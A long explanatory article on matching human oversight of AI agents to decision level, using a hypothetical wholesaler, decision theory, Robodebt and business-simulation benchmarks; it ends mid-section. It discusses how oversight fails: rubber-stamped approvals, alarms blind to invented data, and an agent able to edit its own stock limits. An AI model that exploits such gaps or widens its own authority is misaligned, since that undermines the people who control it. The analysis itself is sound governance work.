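# How much oversight AI agents need for operational and for strategic decisions

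## What it means to hand a decision to an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as payments, databases or email. Organizations use agents to answer customers, fix software, file expenses and buy goods, and much of this work consists of decisions that employees used to make. People who hand a decision to an agent can still authorize, check, stop or undo what it decides, all of which are forms of *oversight*. How much oversight a decision needs depends on what the agent is deciding. Closing a warehouse calls for more oversight than ordering paper napkins, even when the same agent proposes both.

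Definitions of an agent vary, but IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's media and technology regulator, lists common features: some independent planning, decision-making and action, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. For example, an agent given photos of receipts from a business trip reads each one, extracts the amount and the vendor, picks a category and submits the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy before it tries again. A fixed script would not include that step,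 and a chatbot could read the receipts but not submit the claim.

Four components produce an AI agent's behaviour: the model, the "harness" of instructions and guardrails around it, the tools, and the environment of files and systems in which it runs. A firm that buys its model from someone else can still shape the other three. For instance, it can add a rule to the harness that flags every expense above a hundred dollars.

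### One firm, three levels of decision

A hypothetical restaurant-supply wholesaler has three warehouses and one AI agent that handles purchasing. The agent can read the stock database, email suppliers and place orders through the firm's payment system. It reorders stock about two hundred times a week. For example, it orders forty cases of napkins when the count falls below the minimum that the purchasing manager set. Each reorder is an *operational decision*, a frequent choice made within established rules and goals.

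About thirty times a year, the agent negotiates a supplier contract that fixes prices, volumes and delivery terms for the next twelve months. This is a *tactical decision* because it allocates resources or sets rules for operational decisions. In this case, it determines which supplier the agent buys napkins from each week. One day, after comparing storage costs with marketplace fees, the agent proposes that the firm close its warehouses and sell through an online marketplace instead. That would be a *strategic decision*, a rare choice that sets the goals, commitments or boundaries within which people and agents make all other decisions. Organization theorists draw these lines in more than one way, and real cases can fit more than one category.

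All three may reach the manager on the same screen, above the same approve button. Reviewing everything closely takes up managers' attention with minor choices like napkins, but if the firm reviews everything lightly, the few choices that matter most get only a glance.

Spending ten minutes reviewing each reorder would take thirty-three hours a week, most of one manager's job. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for building software around agents, warns that frequent or hurried approval requests can also degrade the quality of review, besides reducing the efficiency that justified using the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends fitting oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing approval where an agent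 has proved reliable. However, a record of good reorders is weak evidence that an agent can make good decisions about closing warehouses.

Managers had to judge how much deliberation a decision needed before they had AI agents. In a 2016 letter to shareholders, Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, separated "consequential and irreversible or nearly irreversible" decisions, which deserve slow deliberation, from reversible ones, which a company should make much faster. As the Los Angeles Times reported in *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016), Bezos complained that big companies too often apply the slow process to reversible decisions and become slow, timid and less inventive. The following year's letter, Amazon's *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, advised companies never to use a one-size-fits-all process. Bezos was worried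 about too much deliberation, but with agents it is at least as easy to have too little, because a single permission setting can remove the review altogether.

### Review, reversibility and authorization

Oversight has three tools. *Review* means examining a decision before or after it takes effect. *Reversibility* is how fully, quickly and cheaply someone can undo an action's effects. *Authorization* means settling in advance who may decide what.

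An *authority limit* is a boundary of amount, type, rate or total within which an agent may act without asking. For example, the wholesaler might let its agent spend up to $2,000 on an order. *Escalation* is when the agent passes an order that exceeds the limit to someone with more authority. A *reserved decision* is one that the organization keeps for named people, however capable the agent is, as the wholesaler's board might do with the decision about the warehouses. Commercial products already offer a simple version of these rules. Anthropic lets users mark each type of action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked, so a user can let Claude read a calendar freely but require it to ask before sending an invitation.

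Reversibility is a matter of degree. Amazon, in a later shareholder letter, calls a decision a two-way door if the company can reverse it with few or no consequences, and a one-way door if reversing it is difficult or impossible. The wholesaler can cancel a napkin order for free until the truck leaves, and return the napkins for a fee after that. A supplier contract binds it for a year unless it pays a penalty. If it gives up its leases and its warehouse staff find other jobs, rebuilding would be slow and very expensive.

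In this example the higher-level decisions are also harder to undo, but lower-level decisions can be hard to undo too. IMDA counts payments, permanent deletions and sent messages as irreversible actions, and all of these may be part of an agent's routine operational work. In the same guidance, IMDA notes that a database change may be hard to reverse because of what it triggers elsewhere, such as a contract or a sale.

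### Four forms of review

The main forms of review differ in what happens when nobody looks.

Under *prior approval*, an action takes effect only after a person approves it, so it does not go ahead if nobody responds. Waiting for approval causes delay, which *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes to reduce with software that traces which of the agent's planned steps depend on the action awaiting approval, holds only those, and lets the others continue. After the approval, the software checks the held steps against current data before they run. The wholesaler's agent could then keep ordering glasses while the napkin contract waits for a signature.

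Under a *waiting period with a veto*, the agent announces what it is about to do and does it unless someone objects in time. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank included both this arrangement and prior approval in their 1978 ten-level scale of automation, which Shneiderman (2020) reprints in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves; at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. If the manager is ill and doesn't respond, the action goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5. IMDA advises companies to deny an action by default when supervisors are unreachable, which a plain veto period does not do. A veto period makes sense where delay usually does more harm than a mistake and somebody is reliably on duty.

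*Later review* lets the action take effect first, and someone then checks all such actions or a sample of them. It takes little staff time and can expose patterns that no single approval would show, such as an agent that steadily over-orders from one supplier. But it gives almost no protection against a single disaster. A random sample of one order in twenty has a 5% chance of including any particular bad order, and the money has already been spent by the time of the check, so later review relies on being able to reverse the action.

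*Alarms on exceptions* let the agent work alone until a signal stops it and alerts a person. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build the software around models, lists sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence as typical triggers. IMDA gives the example of a delivery route twice as long as the median. An alarm catches only what its designers thought to measure. IMDA also describes an agent that invents an inventory figure, which causes later steps to order far too much stock or too little. If the alarm checks each order against the same false figure, every order looks normal.

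The form of review also determines what the reviewer sees. Anthropic found that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval requests, and added a mode to its coding product in which Claude presents a whole plan for approval before it starts. Anthropic reports that users most want to exercise judgement over the overall plan. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in its execution. For example, a reviewer who approves a plan to restock every item below its minimum would not see the agent mistakenly order 4,000 cases instead of 40.

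Firms can combine the forms. Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company whose case IMDA describes, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. It first scored every type of ticket on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of tickets | Examples | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent acts without an engineer; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
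| 30% | Accounting-code updates, failed connections between systems | The agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix; an engineer must approve it |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software to live systems | People do the work |

The change saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study shows that a company can run such a scheme, but it gives no error rates, so it doesn't show whether Dayos divided the tickets correctly. The last 10% of tickets are not strictly reserved decisions, because Dayos intends to reconsider some of them as safeguards improve. None of the tickets concerns what business Dayos should be in, yet even this routine IT work needed three different treatments.

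### Ability, authority and autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes an agent's ability, or how well it performs, from its autonomy, the extent to which its designers let it operate without the user's involvement. People often confuse the two by calling a more capable agent "more autonomous". A very able agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before every action, and a mediocre one can run alone on a simple, well-defined task. Both ability and autonomy are separate from the range of things an agent can do at all, which IMDA calls its action-space, or authority. A program that can only call a calculator, but does so all day unsupervised, has high autonomy and a very small action-space.

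Feng and colleagues then define five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. In their example, a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, the tools and the request stay the same at every level, and only the user's role changes. The last column of the table applies the same roles to one of the wholesaler's supplier contracts.

| User's role | The research request | A supplier contract |
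|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarizes on request | The manager negotiates; the agent looks up past prices |
| Collaborator | User and agent edit a plan, divide the tasks and work in parallel; the user can take over at any point | The manager handles the largest supplier while the agent drafts offers to the others |
| Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for direction and preferences | The agent negotiates, and asks whether price or delivery time matters more |
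| Approver | The agent stops only for obstacles such as a missing password, or to confirm a consequential step | The agent settles every term and asks the manager to confirm before it signs |
| Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read a log and press an emergency stop | The agent signs; the manager can read about it in the log |

A human consultant tells the agent what the result should achieve, while a human approver accepts or rejects something the agent has already chosen. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* recommends the approver's role for work with many lower-stakes decisions, but warns that disengaged approvers may start to rubber-stamp. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that if approvals are a formality, the agent's actual autonomy is higher than its configuration states.

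Evaluators still don't fully distinguish autonomy from ability. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics, most evaluations of autonomy rely on benchmarks of capability. Even the test that Feng and colleagues propose measures the least user involvement an agent needs to pass a task, but no benchmark score can establish how much freedom the agent should have.

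The levels vary widely among products on the market, and sometimes within one product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) classified 30 widely used agents from public documents, without testing them. Chat assistants mostly gave users a role between operator and consultant, while browser agents made them approvers or observers. On business platforms, the user's role depended on the stage of use. On HubSpot's platform, for example, people are closely involved while they design an agent, but may be only observers once a new email or a changed record triggers it. A manager who remembers the careful design stage could easily overestimate how much anyone checks the agent once it is running.

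The five roles describe people's involvement while the agent works, so they don't cover control that people exercise beforehand. Shneiderman has a related objection to single scales of automation, which is that they imply more automation must mean less human control, when good design can provide a lot of both. The wholesaler's manager can control reordering by setting the minimum stock levels and the spending limit, without ever looking at an individual reorder.

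An agent can have different roles for different tasks. *Externalization in LLM Agents* treats autonomy as a harness setting that operators can adjust for each task and tool. The wholesaler could let the agent reorder on its own within its limit, require a signature on every contract, and allow it only to make proposals about the warehouses. An agent that only makes proposals would still have some influence over the outcome. Sheridan and Verplank's scale distinguishes between a computer that offers a complete set of alternatives, one that narrows them to a few, and one that suggests a single course. A board that receives one well-argued plan for closing the warehouses still makes the formal decision, but the agent has already discarded the alternatives.

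## Sorting decisions by organizational level

Someone has to classify the wholesaler's decisions before it can give its agent a different role for each kind. Organization theorists studied this problem in the 1960s, when companies were first deciding what to hand over to computers. Some sorted decisions by how routine they were, and others by how much each decision controlled. Many managers prefer a rival approach, in which they sort decisions only by how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it, regardless of level.

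### Routine decisions can still be important

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, made the best-known distinction between types of decisions in a 1960 book, quoted in Gorry and Morton's *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (1971). A decision is *programmed* to the extent that it is repetitive and the organization has a definite procedure for it, so nobody has to think it through afresh each time. It is *nonprogrammed* to the extent that it is novel, unstructured and consequential. Most decisions fall in between. Gorry and Morton prefer "structured" and "unstructured" because "programmed" wrongly suggests that a computer must be involved.

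Simon also divided decision-making into three phases. *Intelligence* means looking for situations that call for a decision, *design* means working out possible courses of action, and *choice* means selecting one. Rules can cover all three phases of a napkin order. The agent detects that the count has fallen below the minimum, calculates the quantity with a formula, and places the order. With the proposal to close the warehouses, the agent has already done the intelligence and the design, so people make only the choice.

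One weakness of using Simon's definition to sort an agent's decisions is that it treats "novel" and "consequential" as though they go together. A decision can lose its novelty and remain just as important. Gorry and Morton recall that a well-paid middle manager used to make the inventory reordering decisions in most companies, and that the quality of those decisions could greatly affect profits. By 1971, a formula did better than most people for standard items. Reordering had become routine because people understood it better, but a bad order could still be expensive. A company that sorted decisions only by how routine they were would keep relaxing its oversight as its agents improved, regardless of how much harm a mistake could do.

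### Decisions that set the terms for other decisions

Robert Anthony, of Harvard's business school, sorted management activities by purpose. In his 1965 definitions, which Gorry and Morton also quote, *strategic planning* means deciding on an organization's objectives, the resources for reaching them, and the policies that govern those resources. In *management control*, managers make sure the organization uses its resources effectively and efficiently to reach its objectives. *Operational control* means making sure people carry out specific tasks effectively and efficiently. These activities correspond roughly to the wholesaler's strategic, tactical and operational decisions.

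A year earlier, Anthony (1964) had explained in *Framework for Analysis* how the levels connect, calling the lowest "technical control." Strategic planning sets the guidelines for management control, which sets the guidelines for technical control. For example, managers preparing next year's budget take the company's objectives and facilities as given.

Anthony's example of technical control is inventory. If a company knows the demand for an item, the cost of making and storing it, the production time and the loss from an unfilled order, it can calculate the best stock level, and reasonable people will agree with the answer. Anthony also compares technical control to a thermostat, according to a summary of the article at Management And Accounting Web. A thermostat can keep a warehouse at 15 degrees but can't determine whether the company should own a warehouse.

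Strategic plans are much harder to check. Anthony calls appraising their soundness "extremely difficult", partly because they depend on forecasts and on information from outside the company. Even good internal data may not fit the question. For example, the cost figures a company collects to run a plant usually need reworking before they can help it decide whether to close the plant. The wholesaler's agent can look up an exact count of the napkins in its database, but not what the marketplace will charge in three years or whether restaurants would stay with a supplier that no longer had a warehouse nearby.

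Gorry and Morton combined Anthony's levels with Simon's distinction to make a grid, with examples in each cell.

| | Operational control | Management control | Strategic planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | Reordering high-volume parts | Short-term forecasting | Choosing a factory or warehouse location |
| Unstructured | Scheduling jobs on machines | Preparing a budget | Buying another company |

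The grid separates how well people understand a decision from how much depends on it. Gorry and Morton classed the choice of where to put a warehouse as strategic, even though they thought models could largely settle it. Scheduling jobs on machines was an operational decision, but it needed human judgement because nobody had a good model for it. A strategic decision therefore remains strategic even when an agent can calculate the answer.

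The evidence for the grid is thin. *An Experimental Validation of the Gorry and Scott Morton Framework*, a laboratory study with MBA students, acknowledges the complaint that such frameworks lack empirical support. It found firm support for the claim that different types of systems involve different levels of information, but not for any claim about which decisions need the most oversight.

Elliott Jaques, a psychologist who studied a London engineering company after the Second World War, measured a job's level by its *time-span of discretion*, the longest time its holder could use slightly poor judgement before a superior would find out. A clerk who enters orders carelessly may hear about it the same day, but a purchasing manager who chooses mediocre suppliers can look competent for a year. Jaques later divided jobs into levels with boundaries at three months, one year, two years, five years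 and beyond.

Jaques measured people's jobs, but his idea is also useful for agents because their speed can be misleading. An agent may write a five-year plan in ten minutes, but it will still take years to find out whether the plan was good.

The most exact definition of level comes from software engineering. Tan (2026), in *Defining AI-Native Systems*, classifies the decisions that determine how a computer system behaves. Each one selects from a set of options that the level above produced:

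$$x_k \in S(x_{k-1})$$

Here $x_k$ is the decision at level $k$, $x_{k-1}$ is the decision one level above it, and $S(x_{k-1})$ is the set of options that the higher decision leaves open. The definition is recursive because the higher decision was itself chosen from the options left open by the level above it. At the wholesaler, the decision to run warehouses makes bulk contracts possible, and the napkin contract determines which orders the agent can place this week.

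A higher decision can also affect a lower one without removing any options. In Tan's definition, one decision *dominates* another if it determines the other's options, the information available when someone makes it, or the criterion for judging it. If the manager tells the agent to rank suppliers by delivery time instead of price, every supplier is still available, but the agent may choose a different one.

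Tan writes that higher-level decisions have higher stakes but occur less often. Designers only rarely have to choose a system's overall architecture, and they may take months over it because so much depends on it. The running program makes its smallest decisions in as little as a billionth of a second, and each one matters very little. The wholesaler has a similar pattern, with about 10,400 reorders a year, 30 contracts, and perhaps one proposal to close the warehouses. This helps with oversight, because people usually have time for the decisions that most deserve it. But Tan presents this as a general pattern in software, not as a measured result, and organizations have plenty of exceptions.

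Some boundaries between levels also depend on how an organization arranges its decisions. Tan points out that moving a threshold from a settings file into the program's code moves it up one level. Similarly, the wholesaler could fix delivery times in its yearly contracts or let the agent choose them for each order. An organization that changes such arrangements needs to sort its decisions again.

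### Four questions for sorting a decision

These theories suggest four questions to answer before giving an agent authority over a decision. The table applies them to the wholesaler, assuming that each of its 30 contracts covers the same number of reorders.

| Question | Napkin reorder | Napkin contract | Closing the warehouses |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the decision constrain? | This week's napkin stock | Supplier, price and delivery terms for a year | Which contracts, stock and staff the firm can have |
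| How soon does feedback come? | Within days | Over several months | Over several years |
| How clear is the measure of success? | Clear: no shortages and little excess | Fairly clear: price against reliability | Unclear: managers may disagree about what the firm is for |
| How many later decisions inherit an error? | Almost none | About 350 reorders | Nearly all purchasing decisions |

The questions about constraint and inheritance establish the decision's level. Those about feedback and the measure of success indicate how hard it will be to detect a mistake. Mistakes are usually harder to detect in strategic decisions than in operational ones, but not always. For instance, a model may clearly identify the cheapest warehouse location, even though the choice will constrain the firm for decades. An agent could then do most of the analysis, but the decision would still be strategic.

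Judging a decision by its appearance can easily put it at the wrong level. Suppose the agent asks to raise the wholesaler's minimum stock from five days' supply to eight. This is a tactical decision, because the minimum governs about two hundred orders a week and raising it could tie up a lot of the firm's cash. On the screen, though, only one number changes, which looks more trivial than a $2,000 order. Tan separates the power to make a decision from *revision authority*, the power to change how decisions of that kind are made. If the agent can edit its own minimum stock levels, it has revision authority over reordering, whether or not anyone intended that.

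### The case for ignoring level

Bezos's distinction between one-way and two-way doors is much simpler than any of this, because it ignores level and sorts decisions mainly by whether a company can reverse them. In the 2016 letter, a footnote to the short passage on slow decision-making describes the opposite mistake, rushing irreversible decisions. Bezos wrote that companies that do this habitually die before they get large, so large companies provide few examples of it.

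*Designing Decision Rights for AI*, from the information systems research centre MIT CISR, also leaves out organizational level but adds a second dimension. Its matrix sorts decisions by *ambiguity*, which is low when data clearly determine the answer, and by *risk*, which combines the impact of a mistake with the difficulty of reversing it. The paper draws on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. Its examples come from One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company that was running more than fifty AI agents in early 2026.

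| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Example at One NZ | Recommended oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Selecting customers for a marketing campaign | Automate, with a person watching for patterns |
| Consequential | Low | High | Upgrading a customer's plan | Set guardrails; people monitor and handle exceptions |
| Exploratory | High | Low | Writing campaign ideas and content | People monitor, choose and revise |
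| Strategic | High | High | Balancing demand and capacity in the network | People lead; agents analyse and recommend |

The matrix improves on the two doors because it separates two kinds of high-risk decision that need different oversight. One NZ concluded that having a person respond to every customer question would slow the service without necessarily improving the outcome. Agents now resolve more than 60% of customer questions in its app. However, MIT CISR gives no error rates and doesn't compare One NZ with a company that sorts its decisions differently.

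"Strategic" also has a different meaning here than it does for Anthony. Managing power use across a network is difficult and risky, but it is part of running the company within its existing goals. A decision to leave the mobile business would be strategic in Anthony's sense. Ambiguity doesn't correspond closely to organizational level either. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) gave four AI models 30 scenarios at the strategic, tactical and operational levels. Clearing up ambiguities improved the models' decisions at all three levels. Operational requests can therefore be ambiguous too, and people can often clarify them before an agent acts.

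MIT CISR's scheme still accounts for organizational level, though under another name. It divides every decision into framing, acting and learning, and framing includes defining the constraints and the criteria for success. One NZ's leaders set the constraint that the company must never get a price wrong for a customer. The company then used that constraint to decide which customer interactions to automate and which needed a person. In Tan's terms, the leaders' decision about prices dominates all of those later decisions.

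### Two awkward cases

If the wholesaler's agent pays suppliers every Friday, a forged email with new bank details for the glassware supplier could lead it to send $180,000 to a thief. Paying an invoice is an operational decision because it sets no rules and hardly any later decisions depend on it. A firm that matched oversight to organizational level alone would check such payments lightly and lose the money. Bezos's test works better here because the transfer is a one-way door. The matrix also works better, since the payment would be classed as consequential and require a guardrail, such as phoning the supplier before accepting new bank details.

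Now suppose the agent proposes selling surplus glasses to home cooks through an online marketplace for a month. Anthony treats the choice of which markets a company serves, and through which channels, as strategic planning. But the trial risks perhaps $3,000, and the firm can take down the listing in minutes. Preparing a board paper might cost more than the trial could lose. Again, stakes and reversibility are a better guide than organizational level to how much deliberation is worthwhile.

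The second case becomes more complicated if the trial goes well. The agent might sign a contract for small retail boxes, the manager might hire two people to pack them, and a restaurant that has to wait longer for its glasses might find another supplier. Taking down the listing would not undo any of this. A strategic choice that was easy to reverse in the first week can become hard to reverse as people and agents make lower-level decisions that rely on it. The wholesaler could let the manager quickly approve a trial with a fixed end date, while the board still decides whether to continue.

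### What level adds to stakes

In principle, a careful estimate of a decision's stakes would already account for its organizational level, because it would include every later decision that inherits an error. But people tend to estimate only the stakes of the decision in front of them, and thinking about its level can help them notice what they have left out.

Suppose a poor stock setting adds $40 to the cost of each reorder. A single $40 overspend isn't worth a manager's time to investigate, but over 10,400 reorders a year the total is $416,000. Anyone can change the setting back in seconds, but the firm can't recover the money it has already spent.

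Reversibility also helps only if someone notices the mistake, and lower-level records may not reveal a higher-level mistake. Tan describes this problem in programs that tune their own settings. If conditions change so much that no available setting works well, the program keeps tuning while its performance declines unnoticed, because whether it has the right kind of settings is decided at the level above. Likewise, if the napkin contract is terrible, the agent could still place every order correctly and pass every review.

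The level of a decision also affects what counts as evidence of an agent's ability. Gorry and Morton warned in 1971 that success with operational applications did not guarantee success with unstructured problems, which required different models and skills. Sorting decisions by stakes alone would miss this difference. An agent's record on stock orders is much more informative about a large stock order than about a new line of business, even if each decision puts $100,000 at risk.

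An organization has good reason to record a decision's level as well as its stakes and reversibility. Level is most useful for working out who should own the decision and what evidence would justify giving it to an agent. Stakes and reversibility are better guides to how strictly to check each action.

### Robodebt: a policy choice that ran as a calculation

Australia's Robodebt scheme is an unusually well-documented case of an organization classifying a decision at the wrong organizational level, though it used fixed rules rather than AI agents. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated it, and the law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces a long extract from the commission's report.

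For years, the Department of Human Services had compared the income welfare recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch didn't prove an overpayment, so staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, checking with the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. The new scheme covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken 43 years to review at the old pace. The department planned to handle most of them online, with as little staff involvement as possible.

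The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the calculation. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, averaged it over the year's fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had declared for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to show they had not under-reported their income. If they couldn't, it demanded repayment.

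For example, a student might earn $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then study for the other half and receive benefits. The student correctly declares no income while studying. But the annual total of $13,000 averages $500 over 26 fortnights. The system would therefore count $500 as undeclared income in every fortnight of study, and would calculate a debt if that was more than a recipient could earn before losing benefits.

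Dividing a year's income by 26 is clearly an operational step, but choosing to use the average was a policy decision, because the law based benefits on people's actual income in each fortnight so that they received support when they earned little. An expert who reported to the commission concluded in an Austaxpolicy article that averaging was completely inconsistent with the social security policies that governments had developed since the 1980s. According to the commission, making averaging lawful would have required retrospectively changing the basis on which people had received benefits.

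This choice would have ranked well above the level of a calculation on the four sorting questions. It determined how the department would assess hundreds of thousands of people, so any error would affect all of them. Savings gave the government a clear measure of success, but that measure could not distinguish real debts from false ones. Feedback depended heavily on recipients making contact, and only about 40% did in the 2015 pilots.

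Government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and a briefing in February 2015 told ministers that the law would need to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March didn't mention averaging, and it stated falsely that the method of assessing income would stay the same. Cabinet, the highest level of government, approved the scheme without seeing the choice to use averaging, which most needed its attention.

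The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017. A sorting test would not have stopped officials willing to give false answers.

Someone looking only at individual debts could have mistaken them for reversible decisions, or two-way doors, because recipients could challenge them and the department could refund the money, though many were for thousands of dollars. Meanwhile, in September 2016 the scheme grew from a limited release of about 1,000 people to 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those in the online system.

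Appeals tribunal members who reviewed individual cases did find the error. They set aside a number of debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The department corrected those cases but continued to use averaging for everyone else. It did not stop raising debts solely from averages until November 2019, after the government's top legal adviser had concluded that averages could not establish a debt. The government later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.751 billion. Refunds could not undo the distress of people who, in the commission's words, "were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

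The commission also blamed the automation itself, calling the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm (quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*). Officers who contacted employers would have caught many of the false debts, but they could not have checked 866,857 cases in any reasonable time, so someone needed to reject the rule before the department applied it.

Several of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concern that earlier point. The commission recommended that new policy proposals state whether they need a change in the law, and that ministers receive any legal advice on the question with the proposals. It also recommended that agencies that automate decisions make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The wholesaler could similarly require its agent to list the rules, limits or goals that each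 proposal would change. Someone other than the agent would check the list before sorting the decision.

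## Testing what an agent can be trusted with at each level

Once the wholesaler has sorted its decisions, it needs evidence of how well its agent makes each kind. It can watch hundreds of reorders within weeks, but it closes warehouses too rarely to learn how often the agent gets that decision right. Researchers have tried to get the missing evidence from simulated companies, in which agents make years' worth of business decisions without risking real money.

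### Running a simulated company

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with business customers. It can search the sales records, but it can't see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay. The simulation ends if cash falls below zero, and otherwise the score is the cash left on the last day. Sixteen models had three attempts each, and the table gives some of the results.

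| Agent's model | Cash after best attempt | Bankrupt attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 |
| Rule-based program without an AI model | $15.8 million | Not reported |

Only the top three models finished any attempt with more than $1 million, and none beat the rule-based program. Judging agents by their best attempt also makes them look better than they are, because a real firm gets only one attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one attempt and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two.

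Even the profitable attempts might have disappointed an owner. In its best attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol's company had no customers left by day 420, and Claude Opus 4.8's lost all of its customers midway. Running a company down can make sense if the test ends on day 500 and only cash counts, but real owners usually want the business to continue. This is part of why success is hard to measure at the strategic level.

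*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running companies in competition with each other. Eight companies shared one market for 500 simulated days, each starting with $500,000. For comparison, a fixed rule-based policy took each agent's place in turn. Of the 216 company outcomes across 27 markets, 145 were negative and 16 ended in bankruptcy. On average, GPT-6 Astra, the newest OpenAI model in the test, gained $117,000, GPT-5.6 Sol gained $98,000 and Qwen 3.8 Max gained $8,000. Only these three models beat the rule-based policy, which lost $47,000 on average. Qwen's result is uncertain because its average switched between profit and loss when the researchers repeated one set of markets.

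An agent's results over a few good years can be misleading. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran a longer simulation in which agents managed the finances of a lending company with $15 million in cash. Each month, for up to 132 months, the agent could update the accounts, try to raise money, or do neither. Only 16% of the runs lasted to the end. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the simulated economy turned bad.

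Both finance professionals who tried the same simulation kept the company in business. They updated the accounts in 94% of months and built up cash before the downturn. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99% of months. Its company's cash still rose to about $39 million before running out, so an owner who watched only the bank balance would have had little reason to worry for years. The most successful model, Qwen3.5-9B, survived 80% of its runs, against 20% for a version more than forty times its size. Size and general reputation were evidently poor guides to how a model would handle this job.

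Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, tested agents on a narrower strategic task, moving capital between a company's divisions. The agent had to reconcile conflicting advice from simulated heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing. Across 13 scenarios and five models, 60 of the 65 plans obeyed the formal constraints, such as caps on how much any division could receive, but the scoring program marked 21 plans as too timid for the company's situation. In one scenario, the market for a heavily funded division had shrunk by 35%, but Claude 3.5 Haiku proposed moving only 3% of the company's resources.

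A reviewer who checked only whether plans followed the rules would have passed nearly all of them. The finding about timidity is less certain, because the benchmark's designers decided how bold a plan had to be in each situation. They drew on research linking large reallocations to better company performance, but other experts might choose different thresholds. The models were also small or old, each had one attempt per scenario, and no people took the test for comparison.

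### What the agents are compared with

How much losing to a simple program counts against the agents depends on how the program was built. Chen and colleagues tried many settings for theirs in the simulator and reported the best one, whereas the agents had to learn about the same market while running the company. The wholesaler can't replay its own market until it finds the best rule, so it couldn't easily get a program that good.

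*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had agents run a simulated football club for 20 simulated years, trading players, negotiating contracts and investing in facilities. All 15 models lasted the full period, while simple programs without access to hidden information failed in 7 of 9 runs. Of six people who tried it for the first time, four failed, and the best finished at the bottom of the models' ranking. But no model learned what prices the market would accept, even after hundreds of rejected bids.

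The human comparisons differ just as much. The football managers were beginners, while the two finance professionals had at least 8 and 14 years' experience. Two experts with matching experience checked the finance simulator's accounts, so the professionals may have been the same people and already known how the simulator worked. In *MerchantBench* (2026), a year-long simulation of an online shop, three people with no e-commerce experience finished with about nine times the assets of a rule-based program, so beating that program would be a much smaller achievement than beating the rule-based program in *CEO-BENCH*.

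No simulation can remove this difficulty entirely. *Business Arena* (2026) describes a trade-off between realism and ease of evaluation, because real markets have hidden conditions and no single correct course of action, and a simulation without those features is easier to score but leaves out much of what makes business hard. The most useful baseline for a firm is whatever it would use instead of the agent, so the wholesaler should compare its agent with its purchasing manager and its existing reorder formula, using its own records.

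The scores also go out of date quickly. In *CEO-BENCH*, the best result rose from $71,000 with Claude Opus 4.7 to $2.4 million with Opus 4.8, and from $33,000 with GPT-5.5 to $11.3 million with GPT-5.6 Sol. All of these simulations predate the strongest models of December 2026, which would probably earn more. Despite its higher profits, GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt just as often as GPT-5.5.

### Giving the same agent more responsibility

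The simulations so far test different agents in different jobs. To find out whether skill at one level carries over to the next, a test has to change only the job. *FromPitch2Board* (Zang, 2026) does this in another football simulation. At the narrowest level, the agent picks the team and its tactics. At the next, it can also scout and buy players, and at the widest, it also sells players and manages the wage and transfer budgets.

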